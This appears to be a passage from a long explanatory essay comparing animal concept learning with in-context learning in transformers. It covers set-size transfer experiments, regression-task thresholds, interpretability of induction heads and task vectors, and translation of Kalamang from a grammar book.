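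Han and colleagues conclude that the models lack inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. But the comparison with infants is weaker than it looks, because an infant sees the toy move, while nothing in the prompt indicates that the pattern has ended. As with Liu's single-label prompts, A is therefore a reasonable guess for a model that can't solve the final question. This would explain why the drop was largest in mathematics, where Llama 3 8B often scored below the 50% expected from guessing even with ordinary prompts. It explains less of the drop on common-sense questions, most of which the model could answer.

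People seem to resist the pattern, but the evidence is very limited because Han and colleagues tested only four mathematics students, two in each condition. Harlow's monkeys sometimes made a similar mistake, choosing the same side regardless of which object was there. That habit didn't work in his experiment because the food kept changing sides. In the A-not-B prompts it worked every time until the last question, so the models' errors are a sign that they had learned something from the examples.

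## How varied must training be before a model can do tasks it never met?

A learner trained to repeat one answer fails when the answer changes. Varied training should help it transfer to new cases, because finding what many different examples share becomes more useful than memorizing each one. Psychologists measure this with set-size functions, which plot transfer against the number of training items. Researchers have since plotted similar curves for small transformers.

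### From 8 pictures to 1,024

Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, describe experiments in which rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons had to judge whether two pictures were the same. A screen showed one picture above another, with a white rectangle beside them. The animal got food for touching the lower picture if the two matched, or the rectangle if they differed.

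Training began with 8 pictures, which make 64 pairs (8 same and 56 different). Once an animal had learned these, the researchers mixed 10 trials with new pictures into every 90 familiar trials, using each new picture in only one trial. Then they doubled the training set and repeated the cycle, up to 128 pictures for the monkeys and 1,024 for the pigeons.

*Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) reports that all three species scored 50% on new pictures, which is chance, after training with 8 pictures. As the number of training pictures grew, accuracy on new pictures rose until it matched accuracy on the training pictures, about 80% to 85%. The monkeys reached this point with 128 pictures and the pigeons with 256.

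Katz and colleagues argue that an animal shows full transfer only if it scores as well on new pictures as on old ones. An animal that gets 90% of the old pictures right and 70% of the new ones may be using the rule on some trials and something else on the rest. By this standard, GPT-4 showed only partial transfer to addition in base 9, even with 16 worked examples.

Extra practice can't explain the rise. A control group of pigeons trained for just as long on the original 8 pictures, and their transfer stayed at chance on the same tests.

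### Could memory and similarity produce the same curve?

A critic can explain the curve without assuming that the animal learned a rule. Perhaps it memorizes the training displays and responds to a new display as it would to the most similar one it memorized. A larger training set is more likely to contain a display close to any new one, so transfer would also rise with set size under this explanation.

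Pigeons certainly have good memories. Vaughan and Greene (1984) showed them 320 pictures and rewarded pecking at a random half. The pigeons learned to tell the two halves apart, and in a test with 160 pictures some of the memories lasted at least two years. But Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) point out that a bird could beat chance on 320 pictures while remembering far fewer. They therefore gave two pigeons an ever-growing set in which each picture called for a choice of left or right, assigned at random. If a bird knows some of the answers and guesses the others, then

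pictures memorized = (2 · accuracy − 1) · pictures in the set

After 700 sessions, one bird was right 73% of the time on 1,825 pictures, which gives an estimate of about 840 pictures remembered. The estimates for both birds had leveled off at around 830, although the birds were still learning new pictures as fast as ever.

A pigeon could therefore easily memorize 64 pairs. But 256 pictures make 65,536 pairs, about 80 times the estimated limit. The pigeons also learned each enlarged set in fewer trials than the 3,000 to 4,000 they had needed for the first, so they can't have seen most of the pairs even once. Memorizing only the 256 matching pairs and calling everything else different would work in training, but a bird that did this would call every new pair different and score 50% on new pictures.

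Similarity between the test and training pictures is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers chose test pictures that looked unlike the training ones, and the animals' success had little or no correlation with human judgments of how similar the pictures were. Using those judgments assumes that pigeons see resemblances where people do, which is doubtful for birds that treat yellow as similar to red. *Domain is a Moving Target for Relational Learning* (Katz, Sturz and Wright, 2010) provides better evidence, reporting that transfer rose much faster with the size of the training set than an account based on similarity predicts.

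Katz and colleagues also question whether the animals that failed to transfer had memorized anything. In one experiment, pigeons and monkeys learned only half of the pairs from an 8-picture set. The animals then did well on the other half and on inverted versions of the pictures, but failed with new pictures. The researchers conclude that the animals had learned to compare the two pictures, but only when they knew the pictures. Similarly, GPT-2 solved syllogisms with ordinary letters but not with symbols that were new to it. Failure on new items is weak evidence of memorization unless someone has also tested new combinations of old items.

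### Starting with a small set

The figure of 256 pictures for pigeons is probably too high. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues (2009) started new groups with 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The group that started with 32 transferred better than birds that had worked up to 32 from 8. The groups that started with 64 and 1,024 did as well on new pictures as on old ones in their first test. The small first set had apparently taught the earlier birds something that interfered with transfer. Pigeons that started with 32 or 64 pictures transferred as well as monkeys did at those set sizes.

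Pigeons that start training with few pictures eventually catch up. In *Training with Different Initial Set Sizes and Same/Different Concept Learning in Pigeons*, groups that started with 8, 32, 64 and 1,024 pictures all reached about 80% accuracy on new pictures by the end. Returning to narrow training weakened this general skill but did not erase it. When Katz and colleagues returned six expert pigeons to the original 8 pictures, accuracy on those pictures rose by 9 points, while accuracy on new pictures fell by 9 points to about 76% and stayed there over four rounds of training and testing.

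Other experiments show that no particular number of training pictures determines how well birds do on new ones. *Avian Visual Cognition* describes a 1983 study in which pigeons trained with 210 pictures for nearly 20,000 trials. They scored over 80% on those pictures but only 62% on new ones. Clark's nutcrackers scored 66% on new pictures after training with only 8. According to *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016), each doubling of the training set raised their score on new pictures by about the same number of points.

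Newly hatched ducklings need the least variety. Wright and Kelly describe an experiment where ducklings spent 25 minutes with a moving pair of objects, either identical or different. The ducklings then preferred to follow a new pair of objects with the same relation. The variety a learner needs evidently depends on the abilities it starts with and how it trains.

### Two ways to estimate a slope

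The picture experiments tested new pictures under the same rule. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test, with new rules, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers on linear regression. Each task is a rule y = w·x plus random noise, where x is a list of eight numbers and w holds a slope for each. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task, and the network predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it.

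The researchers fixed the number of training tasks in advance, from a handful to about a million, by drawing that many sets of slopes from a bell curve. They trained the network on the same tasks repeatedly, with new values of x and new noise each time. They then tested it on new slopes from the same bell curve.

The advantage of this setting is that both retrieval and learning have exact formulas. A perfect retriever assumes that the prompt must come from one of the training tasks w₁, w₂ and so on. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better:

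retrieval estimate = (c₁·w₁ + c₂·w₂ + …) / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

cᵢ = exp(−Σ (y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over the pairs in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian account of in-context learning with the training tasks as the only concepts. A perfect learner instead allows for every possible slope. Its formula is ridge regression, an ordinary line fit pulled slightly toward zero to allow for noise:

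ridge estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds all the inputs in the prompt, y holds the answers and I is the identity matrix. With a single input variable, the formula reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

A small case shows how differently they behave. Let there be two training tasks, with slopes 1 and −1, and let the noise variance be 0.25. The prompt comes from a new task with slope 0.3, and its first point is x = 1, y = 0.3. Slope 1 misses this point by 0.7, so its weight is exp(−0.49/0.5), or 0.375. Slope −1 misses by 1.3, so its weight is exp(−1.69/0.5), or 0.034. The retrieval estimate is (0.375 − 0.034) / (0.375 + 0.034), which is about 0.83. The ridge estimate is 0.3 / 1.25, or 0.24. If more points like the first one follow, the estimates become:

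| Points in the prompt | Retrieval estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

As evidence accumulates, the retriever's estimate converges on a slope of 1, which is wrong but is the closer of the only two slopes its assumptions allow. The learner's estimate approaches the true slope, 0.3. An experimenter can therefore compare a network's predictions with both formulas instead of inferring its strategy from a test score alone.

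### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the retriever, performing nearly perfectly on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, their predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, and with enough tasks they solved new tasks about as well as any method could.

Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training the networks for longer without adding tasks. Longer training made the networks more like the retriever when there were 2^14 (16,384) tasks or fewer, and more like ridge regression when there were 2^15 (32,768) or more. The second result is surprising because the retrieval formula gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. Above the threshold, the networks improved on unseen tasks even though retrieval would have given them a lower error on the training tasks.

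Similarity between new and old tasks doesn't seem to explain why the networks beat the retriever. With 32,768 training tasks, a new task may lie close to an old one, but the retriever would benefit from this too, and it still did much worse on new tasks. The researchers also tested whether the networks were retrieving tasks imprecisely, without distinguishing between neighboring ones. They replaced each remembered task in the retrieval formula with a range of similar tasks, and chose the width of the range that worked best on new tasks. The networks outperformed this version too.

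Adding input variables gave similar evidence. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible slopes grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the threshold only doubled each time the number of variables doubled, from roughly 2^14 tasks with 8 variables to 2^16 with 32. As with the pigeons, transfer improved faster than resemblance to the training tasks can explain.

The threshold depends on the network and how it is trained. A smaller network had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorize. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, also lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate. Below the threshold, more data from the same tasks made the networks worse at new ones, so adding data can't make up for having too few tasks.

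### People and networks on the same task

In these regressions, every training task was equally common, but real data is uneven. Chan and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify items. As Raventós and colleagues summarize the results, in-context learning emerged only if items came in bursts, as a name does in a news story, and some classes were rare. A network gains little from memorizing a class that hardly ever appears, but it can read the label from the prompt every time.

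In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave people and small transformers the same task. Seven pictures and seven digits alternated around a ring, with another picture in the middle. The correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from the ring picture that matched the middle one. Nobody told the participants the rule, but they learned after each answer whether it was right. They could succeed by discovering the rule or by memorizing which digit went with each picture. Memorizing the pairs is in-weight learning, at least in the networks.

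The researchers varied how often each picture appeared in the middle:

frequency of the picture ranked r ∝ 1 / r^α

With α = 0, all the pictures are equally common. With α = 4, a single picture accounts for 92% of the trials. Afterward, one test used only new pictures, so memory couldn't help. Another put a familiar picture in the middle but no match in the ring, so the rule couldn't help. Random guessing is right 10% of the time.

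| Learners and training | New pictures (rule needed) | No match in the ring (memory needed) |
|---|---|---|
| People, α = 0 | 86% | 7% |
| People, α = 4 | 17% | 97% |
| Networks, α = 0 | nearly 100% | chance |
| Networks, α = 4 | about 10% | nearly 100% |

People's scores at the end of training did not depend on α, so the scores could not be used to tell which strategy a person had learned. In both people and networks, the strategy they tended to learn changed at around α = 1, and very few individuals learned both.

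In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) offer a reason why good use of the prompt would hold back memorizing. A network's weights change in response to its errors, so a network that can get the answer from the prompt makes few errors and stores little in its weights. They cite similar findings in people, who remember less after a delay if they could hold the material in working memory while learning it. The opposite effect presumably has the same cause, since a network that already knows the answers makes no errors that would lead it to learn a rule.

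Learners can acquire both the rule and the individual pictures from a mixture of data. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield drew half of the middle pictures evenly and half from a skewed distribution with α = 2. With this mixture, 62% of the networks and 34% of the people learned both.

The order of training affected people and networks differently. People who had the varied half first learned the rule better than those who had the repetitive half first, and remembered individual pictures just as well. People who began with repetition had trouble finding the rule later, as did the pigeons that started with 8 pictures. The networks gained nothing from either order and lost the first strategy while learning the second. The expert pigeons were more like the people in this respect, because they kept most of their general skill when they returned to the small set.

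Although the two groups made similar choices between strategies, they may not have learned in the same way. The networks had two layers and solved the task with a simple circuit for matching and copying. They had also stored the three-step rule in their weights during training, so only the pairs of pictures and digits in a new ring were new to them.

### Does the ability last?

Longer training can also destroy a model's ability to learn from the prompt. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) credits Singh and colleagues (2023) with finding that this ability can appear during training and later vanish. Singh and colleagues (2025), among others, attribute this to competition between circuits that memorize and circuits that generalize.

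Turnbull and Simon showed that the same rise and fall occurs in a system that has no circuits to compete. They gave the regression problems of Raventós and colleagues to kernel regression, a much older method. It keeps all its training prompts and compares each new prompt with them by a fixed measure of similarity:

prediction = a₁·K(new prompt, prompt 1) + a₂·K(new prompt, prompt 2) + …

K is the similarity measure, and training sets only the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, so kernel regression can't learn which features of a prompt to look at, as a transformer can. As the training data grew, kernel regression first predicted from the average of the training tasks, then came close to ridge regression and handled new tasks well. According to the theory, it finally becomes a retriever. This last phase needs more data than the researchers could use in the kernel experiments, but they observed it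 in a related network with fixed random features.

The middle phase occurs because simple patterns are easier to learn than complicated ones. For a single input variable, the simplest useful clue to the slope is the sum of x times y over the prompt. In the earlier example with slopes 1 and −1, a method limited to this clue would estimate the slope as roughly

Σxy / (number of points + 2)

After ten points at x = 1, y = 0.3, the method would estimate a slope of 3/12, or 0.25. That is close to the ridge estimate of 0.29, although the method has trained only on slopes 1 and −1. To do better on those two slopes, it needs more complicated functions that push every estimate toward 1 or −1. These functions take much more data to learn, and they ruin its performance on new slopes. On this account, a network generalizes to new tasks because it hasn't finished learning its training tasks.

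The result complicates the contrast between rules and similarity. Kernel regression uses only stored examples and a measure of similarity, which is also how the rival account explains the pigeons' success. Yet in its middle phase it estimates new slopes. The pigeon researchers ruled out resemblance between individual pictures, but that doesn't rule out every mechanism based on similarity. Such a mechanism can also satisfy the behavioral definition of task learning, because it estimates the slope from the prompt.

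Turnbull and Simon conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how closely their distribution resembles a bell curve. In one experiment with three input variables, they used four tasks whose slopes averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. A network with fixed random features generalized almost perfectly from these four and had not started to memorize them after a billion training prompts. Each prompt was very long, with 96 points, which made the slopes easy to estimate.

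They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks, far below the threshold of 2^14. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers generalized first and then memorized. When they adjusted the tasks to also match a bell curve's kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur, the transformers kept generalizing until training ended. This is good evidence that the number of tasks alone doesn't set the threshold. It also casts doubt on whether networks above the threshold would keep their ability forever. Raventós and colleagues trained a small network for four times as long and saw no change, but the theory predicts that memorization eventually comes, though possibly only after more training than anyone will ever do.

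### When more variety hurts

Extra training tasks help only if they are the right kind. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) worked out the error of a simplified transformer when the training and test tasks come from different distributions. As a rough guide to their measure of task alignment, they suggest dividing the test tasks' variation in each direction by the training tasks' variation and averaging the results.

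Suppose there are two input variables, and in training the slopes for the first have a variance of 1.5 and the slopes for the second have a variance of 0.5. If the test tasks vary only in the first slope, with a variance of 2, the mismatch is (2/1.5 + 0) / 2, or 0.67. If they vary only in the second slope, with the same variance, the mismatch is (0 + 2/0.5) / 2, or 2. The test tasks are equally varied in both cases, but in the second case they depend on the variable whose slope varied less in training.

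Adding training tasks steadily lowered the error on new tasks when the training and test tasks matched well, but could raise it when they matched poorly, because the model became better adapted to the wrong kind of problem. However, training on exactly the distribution of the test tasks was not always best. The full measure also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers on these regressions.

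### From regressions to language

The networks trained by Raventós and colleagues solved new tasks of a familiar kind. The slopes were new, but they came from the same bell curve as the training slopes, and every answer was still a weighted sum of the inputs plus the same amount of noise. The networks had learned in training how to fit a line, and they used the prompt to determine which line to fit. Raventós and colleagues call these tasks "fundamentally new", which is too strong. When Wang and colleagues replaced a linear rule with a quadratic one, their small models failed no matter how varied the training had been.

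Within that limit, the regression results rebut the sceptical argument that networks only retrieve from a list of training tasks, because retrieval can't explain how some networks beat the best possible retriever on new slopes. A sceptic would have to say instead that these networks retrieved a method for fitting lines. The other side would call that learning, since the method finds the right slope in each new prompt.

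The threshold doesn't carry over to language models. It changed with the size of the network, the number of input variables and the shape of the task distribution, and none of these has an obvious counterpart in a collection of web pages. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide such text into tasks or count them. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow the curve with α near 1, where people and networks switched strategies, but tasks may be distributed differently. For now, a developer can't tell from a training corpus which new tasks the model will be able to learn from a prompt.

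## What do the circuits inside models show?

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In the regression experiments, researchers could tell a retriever from a learner because each had an exact formula. Ordinary language tasks have no such formulas, but researchers can trace the computation inside a model that produces an answer.

Anyone who has a language model's weights can read every number the model computes. They can also change one of those numbers, run the same prompt again and compare the answers. Animal research has no close equivalent, since neuroscientists can record from only some of an animal's neurons or study the effects of an injury.

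A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding, and updates it in a series of layers. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head scores the tokens so far for relevance, takes a weighted average of information from them and adds the result to the current vector. Feed-forward blocks then process each position separately. The last token's final vector determines the prediction. A circuit is a group of these parts, such as heads, that work together. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads each, or 448 heads.

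### Copying what came next

The best-known circuit continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a prompt contains "plum brick", then some other words, and then "plum" again. The circuit works in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a head at "brick" copies information from the previous token, so the vector for "brick" now records that "plum" came before it.
2. In a later layer, a second head, called the induction head, compares the new "plum" with these records and finds the match at "brick".
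3. The induction head copies "brick" to the current position, which makes "brick" more probable as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because "brick" alone gives no sign of what came before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

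in-context score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual token. The score rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change happened in ordinary one-layer models. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough to form induction heads, one-layer models improved too.

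Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of their in-context learning by this measure. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models and describe the evidence there as mainly correlational.

### Is copying a form of learning?

If the prompt had said "plum seven", the circuit would have predicted "seven". The link between "plum" and "seven" would come from the prompt, like the link between "violin" and bad reviews in the coded prompts, so copying is task learning in the strict sense, though a very simple kind. The copying procedure comes from training, but like the monkeys' win-stay, lose-shift strategy, it doesn't contain the answer to any particular problem.

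Copying could still explain successes that look more impressive, because some of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found could copy from examples that were similar but not identical. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines built from four templates, each with its own number as a label. At "January bird", one head attended mostly to "April fish", which has the same template, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right lines. A head like this could carry out the shortcut that Wang and colleagues suggested for film reviews, finding a similar review and returning its label.

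*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit that comes closer to following a rule. One group of attention heads represents tokens by their roles in a pattern, a second predicts which role comes next, and a third finds the token with that role. Given "cup lid cup", "moon tree moon" and then "frog lamp", such a circuit could answer "frog", whereas copying the answer from an earlier example would give "cup" or "moon".

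Olsson and colleagues wrote that the basic copying rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". Niu and colleagues tested this on Pythia and Llama models, and those with at least 410 million weights continued repeated sequences of random tokens correctly 93% to 100% of the time. Rare tokens and interruptions both lowered their accuracy. When ten random tokens interrupted a ten-token pattern and different ones interrupted its repeat, Pythia-12B's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. An ideal induction head would have been unaffected, because the token just before the answer was the same in the pattern and its repeat.

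A harder test used lists of four random words, each followed by the word from a fixed position, such as the second. The model had to infer the position and apply it to a new list. Llama 3.1 8B had these accuracies:

| Position of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First | 87.8% |
| Second | 40.0% |
| Third | 33.8% |
| Last | 99.1% |

Picking one of the four words at random would give 25%. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorization nor a symbolic algorithm that works the same way on any input. The first claim is well supported because the sequences were random. The word lists are the better evidence for the second, because a general method for finding the nth word shouldn't work so much better at the ends of a list than in the middle. The rare tokens are weaker evidence, since even a sound copying procedure might handle them badly. The researchers also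 estimated rarity from a token's place in the model's vocabulary list, and ordinary whole words did better than tokens from every part of that list, so being a whole word may matter as well as being common.

### A task in a single vector

Copying can't explain how a model translates a word that appears nowhere else in the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for the point at which a model has worked out the task but not yet applied it. A typical prompt was "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", with the answer "Yellow".

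They first gave the model the examples followed by an irrelevant word and an arrow, such as "Plum →", and saved a middle layer's vector at that last arrow. Then they gave it only "Corn →", without the examples, and replaced the arrow's vector in the same layer with the saved one. The saved vector came from a prompt that didn't contain the word "Corn".

Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, inserting a vector taken from prompts with examples into a prompt without them kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. Without examples or the vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector could even override examples. When the prompt showed how to pick the last item in a list but the inserted vector came from prompts about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

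Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to particular heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they gave the model prompts with the answers shuffled, put the average in place of one head's output, and measured how much this helped:

effect of a head = p(correct answer with the replacement) − p(correct answer without it)

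In GPT-J, they added together the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects to make a "function vector" for each task. They tested these vectors on questions the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt. Without examples, GPT-J answered 5.5% of them correctly, and adding the vector raised this to 57.5%. For Llama 2 70B, it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J gave the opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55% of the time with it.

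This looks very much like task retrieval. As with GPT-3's trivia, the answers must have come from the model's weights. The vector also had little effect when the researchers added it in late layers, which suggests it triggers a procedure in the layers that follow. Todd and colleagues likewise compare it to a program's reference to one of its own functions.

However, the tasks made retrieval the likely result, because the models already knew capitals, opposites and French and only had to learn from the prompt which of these to use. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained small transformers on linear regression instead. Task vectors also formed in these models when the input format was suitable and the network was large enough. To work here, a vector has to contain information about slopes that the model estimated from the examples.

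*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an inserted vector acts like a single representative demonstration that combines those in the prompt. If so, one vector may be unable to convey a rule that takes several different examples to show.

### When does the vector form?

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 models form a transferable representation of the task mainly just before an answer, rather than building it up steadily as they read the examples. In prompts that alternated "Q:" and "A:", vectors from the colon just before an answer could transfer the task to a prompt without examples, and they worked better when more examples came before them. Vectors from the other formatting tokens almost never transferred the task, even though a simple classifier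 could identify it from them nearly perfectly.

Information about which task the prompt contains is therefore present almost everywhere in the model's activity, but the model puts it in a usable form only where it has to produce an answer. So being able to read a task's identity from that activity doesn't prove that the model uses the activity to do the task.

### Separate heads for recognition and learning

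The behavioral split between recognizing a task and learning its mapping might correspond to different parts of the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* looked for such parts by scoring how each head's output affects the possible labels. Every label has a direction in the model's vector space, and moving the final vector along it makes that label more probable. The two scores are:

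recognition score = size of the part of the head's output that lies along the label directions

learning score = (average push toward the correct label over each wrong one) / recognition score

A head that promotes "positive" and "negative" equally has a high recognition score but a learning score of zero. It helps the model answer with a label instead of some other word, but doesn't help it choose the right label.

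The researchers then removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama 3 8B and tested it on seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were labels from the prompt fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a label from the prompt but chose the wrong one more often.

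Two further tests changed the demonstrations. Scrambling the letters of the demonstration texts left nothing to learn from, and removing the learning heads then made little difference. Replacing the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1" made the recognition heads much less important, but removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy.

Inserting the heads' outputs into prompts without examples gave a similar split. On the classification tasks, outputs from recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level the model reached with examples, while those from learning heads helped less. For writing a film review with a given sentiment, the learning heads' outputs worked better.

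This is good evidence that the two abilities are partly separate, but the names of the heads may overstate what they do. If the recognition heads detected whichever labels a prompt allows, removing them should also have stopped the model from answering "0" or "1", but it didn't. They seem to depend more on familiar label words. The learning heads attended mostly to the new text rather than to the demonstrations. A head that used stored knowledge to judge whether a review was favorable would do the same, and would get a high learning score without learning anything from the prompt.

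Induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. The way induction heads copy labels explains this. If every label follows a colon, an induction head at the last colon attends to the labels after the earlier colons and copies them. This makes every label in the prompt more likely but doesn't distinguish the one that fits the new review.

### Two circuits in a small transformer

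In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced complete circuits for retrieval and learning in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from Markov chains with ten possible symbols. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one, so a 10 × 10 table of probabilities describes the whole chain. They varied how many chains the network trained on and then tested it on new ones.

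The first circuit was a version of the induction head that averages over several matches. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the symbols after the earlier A's are B, C and B, so the circuit predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. It does not depend on information about the training chains and works on new ones.

The second, which they call a task recognition head, turns each pair of neighboring symbols into a code, averages the codes and uses the result to find a stored table:

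task vector = average of code(previous symbol, next symbol) over the sequence

prediction = decode(current symbol, task vector)

When the researchers moved the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network's predictions followed the table of the chain the vector came from. This circuit can predict well from a shorter sequence than the first circuit needs, but in these networks it failed on chains not in the training set.

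As in the regression experiments, the number of training tasks affected which strategy the network used. With fewer than about 94 chains, it learned to retrieve them. With more, it first learned the general method but could later switch to retrieval if there were fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains. The lower threshold depended on which circuit formed first. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled that threshold, without any change to the network's design.

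Gibson and colleagues then built a simplified network that could not form an induction head and had to rely on the recognition circuit. After training on enough chains, it handled new ones almost as well as possible. This required a powerful enough decoder and a task vector of roughly 100 numbers or more, enough to hold a whole table of probabilities. With few training chains, the network memorized them even when the task vector was large enough to hold the table.

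This complicates the case for retrieval in language models. A task vector that transfers from one prompt to another might identify a stored task or contain a rule the model has just worked out. Swapping vectors can't distinguish these, so researchers also have to examine what the vector contains. Gibson and colleagues found that in the retrieving networks, the vector represented which training chain was the likely source, rather than the chain's probabilities.

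### Do the same circuits do everything?

A circuit that explains one kind of in-context learning may matter little for another. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights. Removing the function-vector heads greatly lowered accuracy on tasks with ten demonstrations. Removing induction heads also lowered it, but mainly because some heads belong to both groups. When they kept the heads with the strongest function-vector effects, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights lowered accuracy little more than removing random heads did.

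Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Model size was another reason, since the two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights.

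Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a first step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism, though they did not test whether a model could develop function vectors without it.

Some in-context learning doesn't seem to fit into a single vector. Li and colleagues tried two counting tasks, one of which was to count the colors in a list of three words. Gemma 3 became more accurate as the prompt gained examples, but vectors taken from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. When a question combined several tasks, the vector usually carried only the first task.

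Even when a circuit clearly retrieves an operation, the model can apply that operation to new material. An induction head can link two words that nobody has ever put together. Retrieved operations can also combine. Todd and colleagues made a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list without using any examples of that task:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

The vector made GPT-J answer correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the actual task. But a vector built the same way for translating the last word into French succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 45% with examples.

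## Can models learn a language or a rule system from a text in the prompt?

Most of the mappings in these experiments are small, such as a label, a position in a list or the slope of a line. A grammar book or a legal code contains hundreds of rules that depend on one another, and since 2024 some models have accepted prompts long enough to hold one. A model that could use a language it had not seen in training after reading a grammar book would be learning far more from its prompt than one that learns which label goes with a positive review.

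### A language from one book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The linguist Eline Visser wrote a grammar of it that is more than 500 pages long. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues built a test around this grammar, called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials include the grammar, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The model has to use them to translate new sentences. For comparison, a person who didn't speak Kalamang did the same task with the same materials.

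In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that it learned to translate into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". *The One and a Half Gemini* quotes Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, as giving scores of 58.3 for Gemini, 57.0 for the person and 45.8 for the best earlier model on ChrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Without the materials, Gemini's translations were almost random, so it got the ability from the prompt.

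The claim that Gemini matched a person is less secure. Dean also gave quality ratings, which Computer Weekly reports as 4.36 out of 6 for Gemini and 5.52 for the person. But Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, point out that the rater was the human learner, who was not fluent and was grading their own translations alongside the model's. They also note that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that ChrF does not measure word order.

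### Examples or explanations?

A grammar book contains two kinds of material: explanations of the rules, and example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues separated them by hand and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family. They scored the results with ChrF++, which does take word order into account:

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
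|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone. That advantage shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss under each sentence. A plain word list worked better than the book's explanations in both directions.

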